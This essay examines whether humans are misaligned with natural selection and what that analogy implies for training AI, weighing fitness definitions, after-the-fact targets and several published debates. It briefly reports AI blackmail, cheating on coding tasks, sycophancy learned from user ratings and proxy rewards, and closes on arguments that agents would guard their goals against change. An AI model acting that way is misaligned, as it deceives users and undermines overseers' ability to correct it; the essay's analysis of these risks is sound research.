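A few people do come close to pursuing reproductive fitness. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) is a dialogue between Jacob Cannell, who thinks evolution succeeded with humans by its own standard, and a writer called TekhneMakre, who disagrees. Cannell mentions men who go to great trouble to donate sperm for little or no money, and others who committed serious crimes to father more children. TekhneMakre accepts that these men, and a woman who freely chooses to have a dozen children, probably count as pursuing fitness. Both agree that individuals vary a great deal. TekhneMakre thinks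 very few people pursue fitness this strongly, and the fact that sperm banks have to pay donors supports this.

### Two senses of "maximiser"

In *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, Tekofsky replied to Soares that some people plan their lives around the number and quality of their children. They choose partners who are healthy and likely to be good parents, and give up careers that don't fit with a family. Tekofsky suspected that Soares's thought experiments were persuasive partly because people sensibly fear brain surgery and untrustworthy surgeons, so she proposed gentler ones. In one, a pill makes healthy food delicious and unhealthy food disgusting. In another, a genie offers a single person a perfect partner who will die if ever exposed to fine art. She expected most people to accept the partner and give up the art.

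She is probably right, but people want a perfect partner for many reasons besides having healthy children. One reader said he would take the food pill to lose weight and live longer, and that he had not thought of having more children. An offer can test whether someone pursues fitness only if it would give them more descendants and nothing else they want. Sperm donation comes closer to this than the genie's offer does.

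Tekofsky also described how, during her first pregnancy, she began to feel like part of an organism that spans generations, and her own needs came to seem secondary to those of her bloodline. Another reader pointed out that the timing does not fit a desire to spread her genes. Someone with that desire would have had it before the pregnancy, and would have cared about each cousin about an eighth as much as about themselves. A sudden change at pregnancy looks more like the onset of a mother's love for her child. Natural selection may well explain why mothers feel this love, but it does not follow that they are trying to spread their genes.

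Tekofsky later withdrew the essay's thesis because she had been using "maximiser" in its everyday sense. A student who studies every waking hour except for one evening a week with a partner is maximising their grades in that sense, but not in the strict sense, because they give up some marks for the evening. No person can find the best option every time, so a fair test has to allow for human limits. One reader suggested looking for someone who keeps searching, creatively and without end, for new ways to increase what they care about.

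Even the fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm fail that test. Gwern observed in the discussion that none of them seems to have spent his wealth on having more children, for example by paying a dozen surrogate mothers. Some American states allow surrogacy, although it is illegal in much of Europe and Tekofsky had assumed it was mostly illegal elsewhere too. Elon Musk, Cannell's example of someone with high fitness, could also have had far more children by donating sperm. A few people put having descendants ahead of almost everything else, but it is hard to name anyone who has strictly maximised their number.

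### Human numbers as a measure of success

Soares's argument is about what people try to do, whereas Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) is about the result, which is a separate matter because people can try and fail, or succeed without trying. Cannell calculates that there are more than 10,000 times as many copies of human genes as of a typical great ape species' genes. He considers it irrelevant that many individuals have no children, because that is normal in other species too. He thinks that hunger, lust and love served better than an explicit goal of reproducing would have, because a brain that runs on twenty watts could not work out which of its actions would lead to the most descendants. He also argues that if intelligence usually made species lose interest in reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders died out.

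The absence of ruins from failed civilisations is weak evidence. Humans are the only species known to have developed advanced technology, so there are no known ruins of other successful civilisations either, and we cannot tell from one case how often such species fail.

TekhneMakre objects that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose each animal in a population leaves one surviving offspring on average, so numbers stay level. A new gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than other animals, but it also harms the whole group, and by the time every animal carries it, this harm cuts everyone's offspring by 30%. Carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene takes over. Each animal then leaves 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 offspring on average, and the population shrinks by 23% a generation. Cannell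 finds it absurd to call this a success, and argues that selection between groups works against such genes. TekhneMakre replies that selection between groups is much weaker than selection within them.

The human population has grown from a few million to more than eight billion. That is an enormous success if success means a larger number, but neither a success nor a failure if it means a larger share, because the shares of competing human genes always add up to 100%. Whether either of these was ever a target of natural selection is a separate dispute. A high number on any measure is weak evidence about motives. One of Cannell's readers observed that cattle outweigh humans in total, which they do because people like beef and milk.

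Births below replacement do not cancel past growth, and even a long decline might leave humans ahead on Cannell's scale. Pielke, in *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*, cites a projection by Dean Spears and colleagues in which fertility stays at 1.2 and the population falls to one billion by 2240 and ten million by 2500. Cannell's figures imply that a typical great ape species has fewer than a million members, so ten million people would still score above 10. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) projects fewer than 10,000 people by the year 3000 if fertility settles at about 1.35. Such a collapse would be the failure that Cannell says has never happened. But a forecast this long assumes that people's wishes and circumstances stay the same for centuries, so it would be unreasonable to count it against humans now.

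Cannell rejects all arguments from future decline as circular. TekhneMakre answers that people's present intentions are evidence about the present, and that many people intend to have few children or none. Births have also already fallen, and this makes population growth look like a side effect of other aims. People have recently had about 132 million babies a year, the same as in the early 1980s, but average life expectancy has risen from 46 years in 1950 to 74. At 132 million births a year, the population would settle at about 6 billion if people lived to 46 on average, and at nearly 10 billion if they lived to 74. Much of the recent growth came from people's efforts to keep themselves and their children alive.

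Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argues in *Have We Really Forsaken Natural Selection?* (2023) that selection in its most general form favours whatever tends to exist, including durable ideas and even rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Humanity may do extremely well by this standard, even if the lack of families with fifty children in this rich age suggests that people don't care about spreading their genes. It could last a very long time and might settle other galaxies, though she thinks there is a large chance that it will destroy itself first.

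Gwern objected that this is the old idea of group selection under another name. Another reader made a point that seems more useful, that survival and expansion help with almost any goal. A species that cared only about music would also want to avoid extinction, and might want other planets so it could build more concert halls. If humans settle the galaxy, that will show that they were capable and wanted to survive, but not that they wanted what selection had favoured. Grace herself says people are not trying as hard as they could to have children or reach the stars.

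### Whether a stronger drive would have left more descendants

For most of history, wanting more children would probably have made little difference to the number of people, because where food supply limits the population, extra births mainly lead to extra deaths. An individual who wanted many descendants often did best by becoming rich. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* (2025) describes a collection of about 15,000 wills left by Englishmen between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries, in which the richest men had nearly twice as many surviving children as the poorest. Rich men's children were less likely to die young, and rich men probably found it easier to marry. A man who wanted only money and status would therefore have done fairly well at spreading his genes.

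Around the world, the relationship between income and number of children has generally turned from positive to negative since the Industrial Revolution. Food no longer limits the size of most families, which depends mainly on how many children the parents decide to have. Someone who wanted more could usually raise them. Cannell's defence of indirect drives is therefore persuasive for the distant past but much weaker today, since people can easily work out that a sperm donor will have more children than a man who collects watches.

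### Selection for larger families today

People feel disgust at rotten food but, as Yudkowsky notes in *Thou Art Godshatter*, no instinctive revulsion at condoms. Cannell dates the first condom-like devices to at least 5,000 years ago, but until recently contraception was probably too rare or unreliable for selection to produce such an aversion. Now that people can have sex without having children, those who want children leave more descendants. Tekofsky expected this to make the pursuit of offspring common within a few generations.

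How fast it could happen depends partly on how much of the variation in family size is genetic. Breeders predict the change in a trait over one generation with the formula

*R* = *h*² × *S*

where *S* is the difference between the average of the parents, counting each parent once per child, and the average of everyone in their generation, and *h*² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit genetically. Suppose ten women have 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 children. They average 1.6, but the average child comes from a family of 2.25, because large families supply more of the children and childless women supply none. *S* is therefore 0.65. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (2026) puts the genetic share at about 0.15. If the fathers follow the same pattern, the next generation would have about 0.1 more children each, other things being equal, and it would take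 around five generations to get back to 2.1.

Other things have not been equal, because social change has been reducing family size almost twenty times as fast as selection would increase it in this example. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the average country has been losing about 0.062 births per woman every year, or nearly 1.9 over a thirty-year generation. The gap will eventually narrow, because birth rates cannot fall below zero. But *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* also argues that widespread birth control reduces the opportunity for selection. If nearly every family had two children, *S* would be close to zero.

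Research on when women have children supports the same conclusion. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) observes that selection strongly favours women who have their first child early, yet during the second half of the twentieth century, women in Europe and the United States began having children at older ages. Genetic variants associated with a late first birth are also associated with having no children. Selection still acts on people, but culture and economics have so far outweighed its effect.

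Culture can also favour large families. Some of Cannell's readers expect groups that have many children, such as the Amish, to replace groups that have few. This could happen much faster than genetic change if the children stay in the group. One reader doubted that they would, because every community is open to outside influence and keeping young people in might require harsh rules. National figures show no reversal yet. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick studied 236 countries and territories and found that 219 have a downward trend of their own, with none levelling off.

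If selection does eventually raise birth rates, it need not produce people who care about genetic fitness. One of Tekofsky's readers thought that such an abstract goal would be very hard for selection to build into a brain, and that a tendency to be drawn to religions that encourage large families would be easier. A stronger love of babies might also work. The descendants of such people might have eight children each, want no more, and still expect to be paid for donating sperm.

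## The objection that the target is chosen after the fact

Suppose people came to have eight children each and wanted no more. They would meet natural selection's target if it was care for one's children, but not if it was as many descendants as possible. Critics suspect that people on both sides of the argument use an after-the-fact target, which is a goal that someone attributes to a process only once its outcome is known. The choice of goal then decides the verdict. Someone can point to contraception and say that selection failed because its target was offspring, or point to eight billion people and say that it succeeded because its target was numbers.

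### Several meanings of fitness

Biology has no single definition of fitness that could settle the matter. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, open with the remark that fitness is "something everyone understands but that no one can define precisely". The word can describe a particular organism or a type of organism. If lightning kills one of two identical twins in childhood, the twins end up with different numbers of children, but their genes gave them the same prospects. Biologists who study types mostly use one of these measures:

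- Absolute fitness is the number of surviving offspring that an organism of a given type can expect over its life.
- Relative fitness compares that number with the average. If the average is two, a type that can expect three has a relative fitness of 1.5.
- The growth rate of a lineage is how fast it multiplies per year instead of per generation.
- The chance of establishment is the probability that a new variant, which starts with a single carrier, survives its first risky generations and spreads.

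These measures can give different results. Suppose one kind of animal has 0.2 offspring a year and lives for ten years on average, while another has 0.4 a year and lives for five. Both can expect two offspring in a lifetime. But after subtracting deaths, the first lineage grows at 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a year and the second at 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the second will soon outnumber the first.

A changing environment adds another problem. One type of plant might leave 3 offspring in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one, while a less variable type leaves 1.5 and 0.9. If wet and dry years are equally common, the first type averages 1.6 offspring and the second 1.2. But one wet year followed by one dry year multiplies the first type's numbers by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the second's by 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so the first type eventually dies out despite its higher average.

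Smith and colleagues simulated a similar plant, whose seeds can either sprout or wait in the soil. The best share of seeds to sprout each year was lower when they measured success by a new variant's chance of becoming established than by long-run growth. The choice of measure can therefore change the answer to a biological question. Smith and colleagues do not claim that natural selection maximises any of these measures.

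For people, the choice of measure affects who counts as fit. A woman who has three children by 25 and a woman who has three by 40 are equally fit by lifetime offspring. But the first woman's descendants will make up a larger share of later generations if the population is growing, and a smaller share if it is shrinking.

### Whether natural selection maximises fitness

Ecologists often assume that natural selection produces animals that behave as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, but most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify this assumption. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* distinguishes four things it could mean.

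| Whose fitness | Where populations settle | Which way they move |
|---|---|---|
| The population's average | Exactly where the average is at a maximum | Towards a higher average |
| Each organism's own | Exactly where every organism does as well as it could | Towards that point |

All four claims have counterexamples, at least in models. When some bushes evolve trunks, they shade and weaken their neighbours, so the tall form spreads. Once every plant has a trunk, each spends energy on wood that it could have spent on fruit, so selection has lowered the average number of offspring per plant.

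Sickle-cell disease is a counterexample to the claim that populations settle where every organism does as well as it could. One copy of the sickle-cell gene variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause the disease. Suppose people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none have 0.9 and people with two have 0.2. The variant then settles at a frequency of about 11%, and only about a fifth of people have one copy. Even if everyone started with one copy, about half of the next generation would have none or two.

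In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher published a theorem that seems to guarantee that average fitness always rises, at a rate that depends on the genetic variance in fitness, which can never be negative. On the modern interpretation, the theorem covers only the part of the change that would occur if selection made some genes more common while each gene's average effect stayed the same. In the case of the bushes, the effect of a trunk changes as trunks spread, and the theorem leaves that out. The biologist Alan Grafen later proved links between changes in gene frequency and optimal behaviour. Birch accepts the proofs but points out that a population of perfectly adapted organisms may still be unstable, and that the proofs assume no mutation.

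Birch accepts that some traits come close to maximising fitness, but he thinks theory alone cannot support a universal rule. He thinks biologists should instead work out which conditions make maximisation likely and test whether those conditions held for a particular trait.

So "evolution optimised humans for fitness" is at best a rough summary. But writers on AI did not invent fitness as a target to suit their argument. Hamilton published his account of inclusive fitness in 1964, and ecologists have long used such measures to predict how animals behave.

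### Fitness as a measure of selection

Some critics of the comparison argue that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait and was never the target. For example, suppose someone breeds moths for a light colour, and one gene variant makes moths light while another makes them dark. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light variants, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark ones. The breeder keeps all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth passes on 100 gene copies, the 120 light variants in the original population leave 5,400 copies and the 80 dark ones leave 2,600. The light variant therefore has a fitness of 45 and the dark variant 32.5.

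The breeder wanted light moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness. The two numbers measure how strongly that preference favoured one variant. If the breeder had liked dark moths, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness.

The trait that natural selection favours can change repeatedly. Dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Some bacteria make a toxin together with an antidote. While they are rare, the toxin kills their competitors. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that stop making it do better. The antidote then becomes useless too, and after it disappears, making the toxin is an advantage again. The critics argue that if selection has no constant target, we should expect people to want the particular things it favoured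 in their ancestors, such as food, status and the survival of their children, which people mostly do want.

One can reply that a target may stay constant while the means change. A program that learns the board game Go by playing improving versions of itself is rewarded for winning throughout, even though its early tactics stop working. The critics answer that winning positions look much the same whoever the opponent is, so training pushes the program steadily towards one recognisable result. Nothing comparable happened to early humans, who were rewarded for eating, mating and much else, and had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at.

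The target of selection can be described as fitness or as the drives people now have, and either description can become untestable. If a trait spreads, its carriers left more descendants, so no trait that spread could count against the claim that selection favoured fitness. The claim that selection favoured people's current drives is also untestable if the list of drives comes from asking people what they want. A list based on other evidence, such as what a forager would have needed to raise a child, could turn out to be wrong, so it would tell us more.

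People can also choose how broadly to describe a drive. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then people eliminated smallpox with vaccines and international campaigns. The behaviour was new, but it expressed fear of death and concern for others, which are very old motives that an ancient listener would have understood. Someone who thinks human values survived the growth of human power can use the broad description, based on those motives, while someone who thinks values changed can use the narrow one, based on the behaviour.

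Supporters of the argument about small families can also choose the target after the fact. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tended to have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers, and some foragers kept families small through infanticide or neglect. The argument is that people inherited a way of weighing children against other things, and that it still works as it always did. However, infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy. And if the argument can explain both large families and small ones, its supporters need to say beforehand which circumstances should lead to which.

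### Which organisms and which copies count

Anyone who judges evolution by its results has to decide how to measure them. The species with the most members is probably *Pelagibacter communis*, an ocean bacterium with about 10²⁸ members, or roughly a billion billion for every human. Plants come first in total mass, mostly because of trees, while algae and grasses come first in the flow of energy through living things. Humans come first if one counts all the energy that a species controls, including the output of its power stations and the fuel in its cars. But probably no one would propose that measure without having humans in mind.

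These rankings matter much more to Cannell's case that humans are a success for evolution than to Soares's claim about what people want, which could be true whether humans ranked first or last.

Even for a single family, it is unclear what counts as a copy. In a comment on *humans aren't fitness maximizers*, the AI researcher Alex Turner asks whether genetic fitness has to involve genomes, or whether the same information stored in a computer would count. Every ancestor who passed on traits also passed on DNA, so the history of selection cannot show whether the target was DNA or the information it carries.

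*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that natural selection favours heritable traits, whatever encodes them, rather than DNA molecules themselves. DNA takes few resources to make, so if selection favoured copies of the molecule for their own sake, one would expect cells to be full of spare genomes. They are not, and human red blood cells even discard the nucleus that contains the genome. The essay therefore calls it confusing to say that people care about passing on some of their traits but not about their genes, since in the relevant sense these are the same thing. It adds that most people want a future with many people much like themselves, and so are at least partly aligned with natural selection.

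The point about molecules seems right, but the second inference is weaker. Selection works on differences between individuals. Someone who hopes that humanity will survive wants their rivals' traits to survive as much as their own, so that hope never had a selective advantage over indifference to strangers.

The point about molecules does change how to judge Soares's example of children who move from biological bodies to silicon. These children are a complete failure if the target is DNA, but they may be a great success if it is heritable traits in any medium, because their parents' traits could last far longer in silicon than in flesh. The parents' love is the same either way, so the example still shows what parents care about. Whether the parents have missed the target, however, depends on a definition that nobody had to settle before computers existed.

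One reader of the essay agreed that molecules were the wrong target but did not agree that people are aligned. People have many more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, so the reader thought that whether to call them aligned or misaligned was a matter of interpretation. The reader also thought that an AI would probably count as misaligned if it followed its training signal only as closely as people follow the goal of having babies.

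People can also choose targets for themselves after the fact. Alex Flint, in another comment on Soares's essay, observes that there are so many ways to explain behaviour by values that people can make almost any goal fit what they do. He thinks the explanation can then become partly true. A young person who wrongly decides that they ultimately want money may spend a lifetime behaving more and more as if they did. If so, even a person's sincere statement that they have always wanted to maximise one thing is weak evidence about what they wanted at the start.

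### How much a free choice weakens the evidence

Suppose there are ten reasonable candidates for the target, and human behaviour fits each with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. On average, it would fit eight of the ten. But the chance that it fits all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so someone looking for a failure has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If the probability were only 0.2 for each candidate, behaviour would fit two of the ten on average, and someone looking for a success would have the same 89% chance of finding at least one.

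A failure that someone found by searching should therefore change few minds. Suppose a reader considers the good fit and the poor fit equally likely. If a critic names one target in advance and people miss it, the reader should become 80% confident that the fit is poor, because a miss is four times as likely with a poor fit as with a good one. If the critic instead searched through all ten candidates and reported one miss, the reader should be only about 53% confident, because the search would have found a miss 89% of the time with a good fit and almost always with a poor one.

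Real candidates are not independent. People with many children usually have many grandchildren, and both numbers affect how many copies of their genes exist. If all ten candidates always gave the same verdict, searching through them would give no advantage. But the candidates in this debate clearly do not agree:

| Candidate target | Do people meet it? |
|---|---|
| Each person has as many descendants as they could | No |
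| Human genes have more copies than those of a typical great ape | Yes |
| Humans outnumber every other species | No |
| Humans control more energy than any other species | Yes |
| Parents care for their children | Mostly |
| People want to spread their genes for its own sake | Rarely |

Anyone could lengthen this list in either direction, so counting the rows would settle nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares can partly answer this objection, because inclusive fitness was a standard measure in biology long before anyone used it in an argument about AI. But they already knew about contraception when they applied the measure to people, and they could as reasonably have chosen care for offspring, which selection also produced. Cannell chose the number of gene copies knowing that there were billions of humans. His choice seems harder to defend as an account of what selection favoured, since a gene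 can spread while the population shrinks, but it may be a reasonable measure of whether a species has done well.

Searching for a failure is legitimate when the aim is to show that selection can produce a mind that wants something other than what selection favoured. One clear case is enough to show this, however long someone looked for it. The 89% figure is a problem only for claims about how often this happens, or how likely it is to happen with AI.

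### Whether anyone could have predicted ice cream

Hindsight also affects claims about what was predictable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would have been hard to predict that humans would enjoy ice cream, and that it will be similarly hard to predict what a trained AI will pursue once it becomes powerful. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treat this argument as central to the book's case and reject it. All three co-founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer.

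Early humans had fruit, honey and meat, but nothing that combined as much sugar and fat as ice cream. Yudkowsky imagines an alien who knows that these people needed energy and salt. The alien might predict that their descendants' favourite treat would be bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but shops sell ice cream instead.

People have since tried bear fat with honey and salt, and it is apparently rather good. So the alien would have been right that humans would like the mixture, and wrong only about what they would buy. Ice cream is also sweet and fatty, and people like many similar foods, such as milkshakes, frozen yoghurt and gelato. It looks fairly easy to predict that humans would like sweet, fatty food in general, but very hard to predict that a frozen dairy product would become the popular form. Much of that difficulty is unrelated to human taste, because the alien would have had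 to foresee dairy farming and refrigeration, and realise that cows are easier to keep than bears. A fair test of taste would offer both foods at the same price.

Whether the broad prediction is good enough depends on what someone wanted from the process. Sucralose satisfies a broad liking for sweetness but supplies no energy, so correctly predicting that liking would do little to reassure an observer who cared about nutrition.

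Predictability also depends on what the observer knows. An observer who knew only that selection had favoured getting enough energy would not expect people to seek out a sweetener that contains none. But an observer who understood taste receptors could predict that people would like anything that activated them in the right way, whether or not it contained energy. Developers of AI can watch how a system behaves in millions of new situations, but they know much less about the internal mechanisms that play the role of taste receptors in it.

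A different reply is that people come to like ice cream through ordinary learning. Evolution gave people brain circuits that reward them for eating sugar and fat. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits respond, and the person learns to look for more. Nobody craves ice cream before they have tasted something like it. On this account, developers should simply avoid rewarding an AI for behaviour they do not want.

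The comparison does have the problem raised in the reply. People today are new individuals whose brains learned in the modern environment from the start, not ancestral humans moved into it. Different desires in people who grew up in different worlds are weak evidence about how a single trained system will behave when its circumstances change. Ancestral humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have tied a reward to it, whereas an AI trained on human writing constantly encounters human values.

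The advice to avoid rewarding bad behaviour is sound, but following it requires recognising bad behaviour every time. Ice cream is rewarding because the reward circuits that evolution produced respond to taste, which is only a proxy for nutrition. Developers also have to build something that assigns rewards, often another trained system whose exact criteria they do not know. If that system responds to a proxy, the AI can learn behaviour that nobody meant to reward.

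Barnett and colleagues also prefer to compare AI training with learning within a lifetime, because both directly change the network that determines behaviour. They expect a child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest to come to think so too, so in their view you do get what you train for. This is usually true of a single child but less reliable over longer periods. Medieval Europe taught that such lending was a sin, but the teaching gradually failed as trade made lending more useful, and Europe later built banks. This example is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear than Barnett and colleagues may have intended.

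### The charge that the theory cannot fail

Barnett and colleagues argue more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither language models nor how easy such capable systems would be to make friendly. When the evidence arrived, the two maintained that it had been compatible with their theory all along. Barnett and colleagues add that nobody can check a theory against existing machines if its only testable predictions are about future superintelligent ones.

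Their main example is a list of AI misbehaviour from the book's online supplement. It includes blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, and a version of ChatGPT that became extremely sycophantic after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what we would expect if AI systems had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the list fits human drives better.

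This is a good objection to the list, but their alternative has the same weakness. People have done almost everything at some time, so anyone who searches history can find a human precedent for nearly any misbehaviour. To tell the theories apart, someone would have to name in advance a behaviour that alien drives would make likely and human drives would make unlikely. One reader pointed out that even then the result might matter less than both sides suppose, because a superintelligent person with selfish aims could be dangerous without being alien.

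Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting a friendly AI to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague could be planning to poison everyone, but it isn't sensible to believe this without specific evidence. The comparison depends on what we already know about colleagues, who often bring in cookies and very rarely poison anyone, even though they could. AI systems also have a long record of friendly conversations, but so far only in situations where they could not have taken control of anything important. That record is good evidence of how they would behave in similar situations, but weaker evidence of how they would behave in very different ones.

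Another reader defended arguing for a danger before there is evidence of it. Some failures may appear only in systems more capable than any that exist, so we would not see them today whether or not the danger was real. This is a legitimate way to reason, since an engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a forty-tonne lorry before one drives across it. But the engineer relies on measurements of steel and on a theory that has correctly predicted the behaviour of many other bridges. An argument about superintelligence would be more convincing if the same reasoning had led someone to write down a surprising prediction about weaker systems that later proved correct.

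### Targets that people state in advance

A modest version of the argument from evolution survives nearly all these objections. It claims only that selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it, which *The Evolution Argument Sucks* and many other critics accept. The claim holds whether the target was copies of DNA, number of offspring, inclusive fitness or the total mass of the species, because hardly anyone makes any of these their overriding aim. That includes people who understand natural selection well and know that it produced them. Critics can name targets that people do want, such as sex or the safety of their children, but these examples do not refute the claim that selection can fail to produce a desire for its target.

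Breeders provide cleaner cases because they know what they are selecting for. Dairy farmers have bred cows for milk for centuries, and no cow tries to increase her milk yield. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep, and some collies try to herd children. A dog can herd and enjoy it, but a cow has no way of thinking about yield. This suggests that selection may produce a desire for its target more easily when the target is a behaviour than when it is a distant result. AI developers ask for both, since they may want a system to answer politely and to leave its users better off.

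AI developers, like breeders, can state their aims before they begin, so the objection that the target is chosen after the fact is much weaker against claims about AI than against claims about evolution. If a company says it wants an honest assistant and gets a dishonest one, we don't need a theory of fitness to tell that it missed its stated aim.

Even a stated aim leaves some room to choose the target afterwards. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give honest advice, and trains it partly on users' ratings. If the chatbot then starts to flatter people, one observer will say the training failed because the company wanted honesty, while another will say it worked because the company rewarded high ratings, which the flattery may have earned.

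Training may also be unable to distinguish between two targets. In one experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They had wanted it to look for cheese, but looking for the corner would have earned the same rewards during training. Some critics of the evolutionary argument call this consistent behaviour, since the mouse went on doing what had earned it rewards. That is true, but the mouse still did not do what the researchers wanted. Stating the target in advance makes it possible to recognise such a failure, but preventing one requires training examples in which the two targets require different behaviour.

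### What a fair test would fix beforehand

Before anyone looks at the results, a fair test of whether a process produced a mind that wants its target would need to settle at least these points:

- The quantity, in units that someone can count. "Fitness" is too vague, but "surviving grandchildren" might do.
- Whether the test concerns what the mind tries to do or what it brings about. A man who has many children by accident passes one test and fails the other.
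- The individuals and the period. Human numbers look very different in 1950, in 2026 and in a projection for 2500.
- How close is close enough. Wanting three children instead of ten could count as a near miss or as a complete failure.
- What forecasters may know. Someone who has studied taste receptors has an easier task than someone who knows only that food was scarce.
- How many targets the researchers will try, with a promise to report every result.

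Birch's advice to biologists fits this approach. A biologist would specify the conditions under which a trait should come close to maximising fitness, then check whether those conditions held, rather than assume that selection maximises fitness or that it never does. For human motives, the conditions might include how long the environment stayed the same and whether people could recognise the target.

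Such a test would be cheap to run for taste. Researchers could give forecasters a description of human taste receptors and a list of the foods that foragers ate, then ask them to rank twenty modern foods by how much people would like them. They would compare the ranking with the choices of people who had never eaten any of the twenty, with all the foods priced equally. They could also ask the forecasters how nutritious each favourite would be, to find out whether the errors concerned people's tastes or the nutrition those tastes evolved to secure.

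Before training an AI system, developers could publish what they want it to pursue, which behaviour would count as a failure and how many situations they will test it in. If they tested ten and reported two failures, readers would know that the system had passed the other eight.

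## Thought experiments about enhanced humans

No enhanced humans exist yet, so arguments about what they would want rely on imagined cases. Several come from an April 2023 interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned Yudkowsky about how far people have moved away from what natural selection favoured.

### The offer of healthier children

Patel asked Yudkowsky to suppose that someone bred people to be friendly and cooperative as well as more intelligent. Patel expected that after many generations these people would be both very clever and very friendly. Yudkowsky replied that such a project would start from minds much like ours, many of which already have the traits the breeders want. He still saw dangers, because breeders who select for one trait usually change others too, and people nicer than anyone has ever been would have an untried psychology that might go wrong in strange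 ways. He did not think the example was much like building an AI.

Patel then argued that people have stayed fairly close to what evolution selected for, since most still want and have children, and care for their relatives. Yudkowsky answered that people move further from genetic fitness as they get smarter, because intelligence gives them options that their ancestors never had. For example, parents might be offered children who were still similar to them but a bit smarter, a bit more cheerful and much healthier, if they let someone replace the children's DNA with a more durable material. Yudkowsky thought that many people who want children would accept.

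Patel first replied that a gene copied into another material is still a copy. Yudkowsky ruled this out by specifying that the procedure would rewrite the information as well. Patel then predicted that most people would refuse. Yudkowsky thought they would refuse only because the offer sounds weird, and that it would sound less weird to smarter people. He asked Patel whether parents would still choose sicker children out of attachment to a particular molecule if all their friends were already doing it. Patel said he would take the offer but doubted most people would.

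Like Soares's example of children who move to silicon, the offer separates love of children from attachment to DNA. Accepting it would be weak evidence that a person had lost their ancestral values (the drives and attachments people inherit from evolution), because love of one's children is one of those values. Yudkowsky's prediction that parents would accept depends on this love, since parents who no longer cared about their children's health would have no reason to accept.

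A refusal would be harder to interpret. Some couples go through years of fertility treatment before considering adoption, which suggests that a genetic connection matters to them, but they may also want to experience pregnancy or avoid a long adoption process. Yudkowsky's appeal to intelligence adds another difficulty, because if smarter people are supposed to accept, one can always dismiss those who refuse as not smart enough. He noticed that this was awkward, so he asked Patel to imagine that the procedure was normal. That version is fairer, but it no longer tests the effect of intelligence, because people of ordinary intelligence accept many procedures that once seemed bizarre, such as organ transplants.

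To test whether enhancement threatens parents' love for their children, we could instead imagine a pill that makes parents much happier by ending their concern for their children. Most parents today would presumably refuse it. If most enhanced parents took it, they would already have lost something that parents have now, regardless of what had happened to their DNA.

### Predicting choices that nobody has faced

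Finally, Patel argued that people already live very differently from their ancestors and still have children. He considered this better evidence than guesses about an offer nobody has made. Birth rates have fallen a long way, as the section on reproduction described, but most people still become parents.

Yudkowsky said that people keep their DNA because nobody has shown them how to get everything they want without it. He pointed out that Patel could use standard laboratory methods to fill a gallon jar with copies of his own DNA, but had not. He added that, by Patel's reasoning, nobody should expect the calendar ever to show 2024, since no year so far had been 2024. Patel replied that we have strong reasons to expect the calendar to advance and much weaker ones for predicting preferences. He would not assume that people would choose to have four eyes just because it improved their vision.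 Yudkowsky agreed that people have no established preference for four eyes, but said they have a well-established one for making their children healthier.

Patel extrapolated from what people do, whereas Yudkowsky extrapolated from what they want. When the options change, what people want is usually a better predictor of their choices than what they did before. Someone in 1850 who knew only that travellers rode horses would have predicted more horses, but someone who knew that travellers wanted to arrive sooner could have predicted that they would switch to anything faster. This only works if the want is described correctly, however. Until recently, parents could rarely choose between a healthy child and a child with their genes, so their behaviour is consistent with wanting either one or both.

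Yudkowsky was also assuming that the want itself would last, which is reasonable for people like us but less so for enhanced humans.

### Why an agent would protect its values

The main argument that values would survive enhancement is that people judge a change to their values by the values they already have. In one thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered, a pill that would make him want to kill people. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that he would refuse because he expects the pill would lead him to murder people, which his current values oppose. A machine that wanted only paperclips would refuse to stop wanting them for the same reason.

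The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a general version in a 2008 talk (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009). He imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to want to burn them. The agent would then work against everything it had cared about, so while it still loves books, it has good reason to guard against such persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this aim goal-content integrity. He argues that for software, which can copy itself or move to another machine, this aim may matter more than survival.

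The argument predicts what an agent would try to do, not whether it would succeed. Arbital notes that an agent may want to keep its values but lack the skill to change itself safely. An enhanced human might be determined to keep loving their family but not know which changes to their brain would affect that love.

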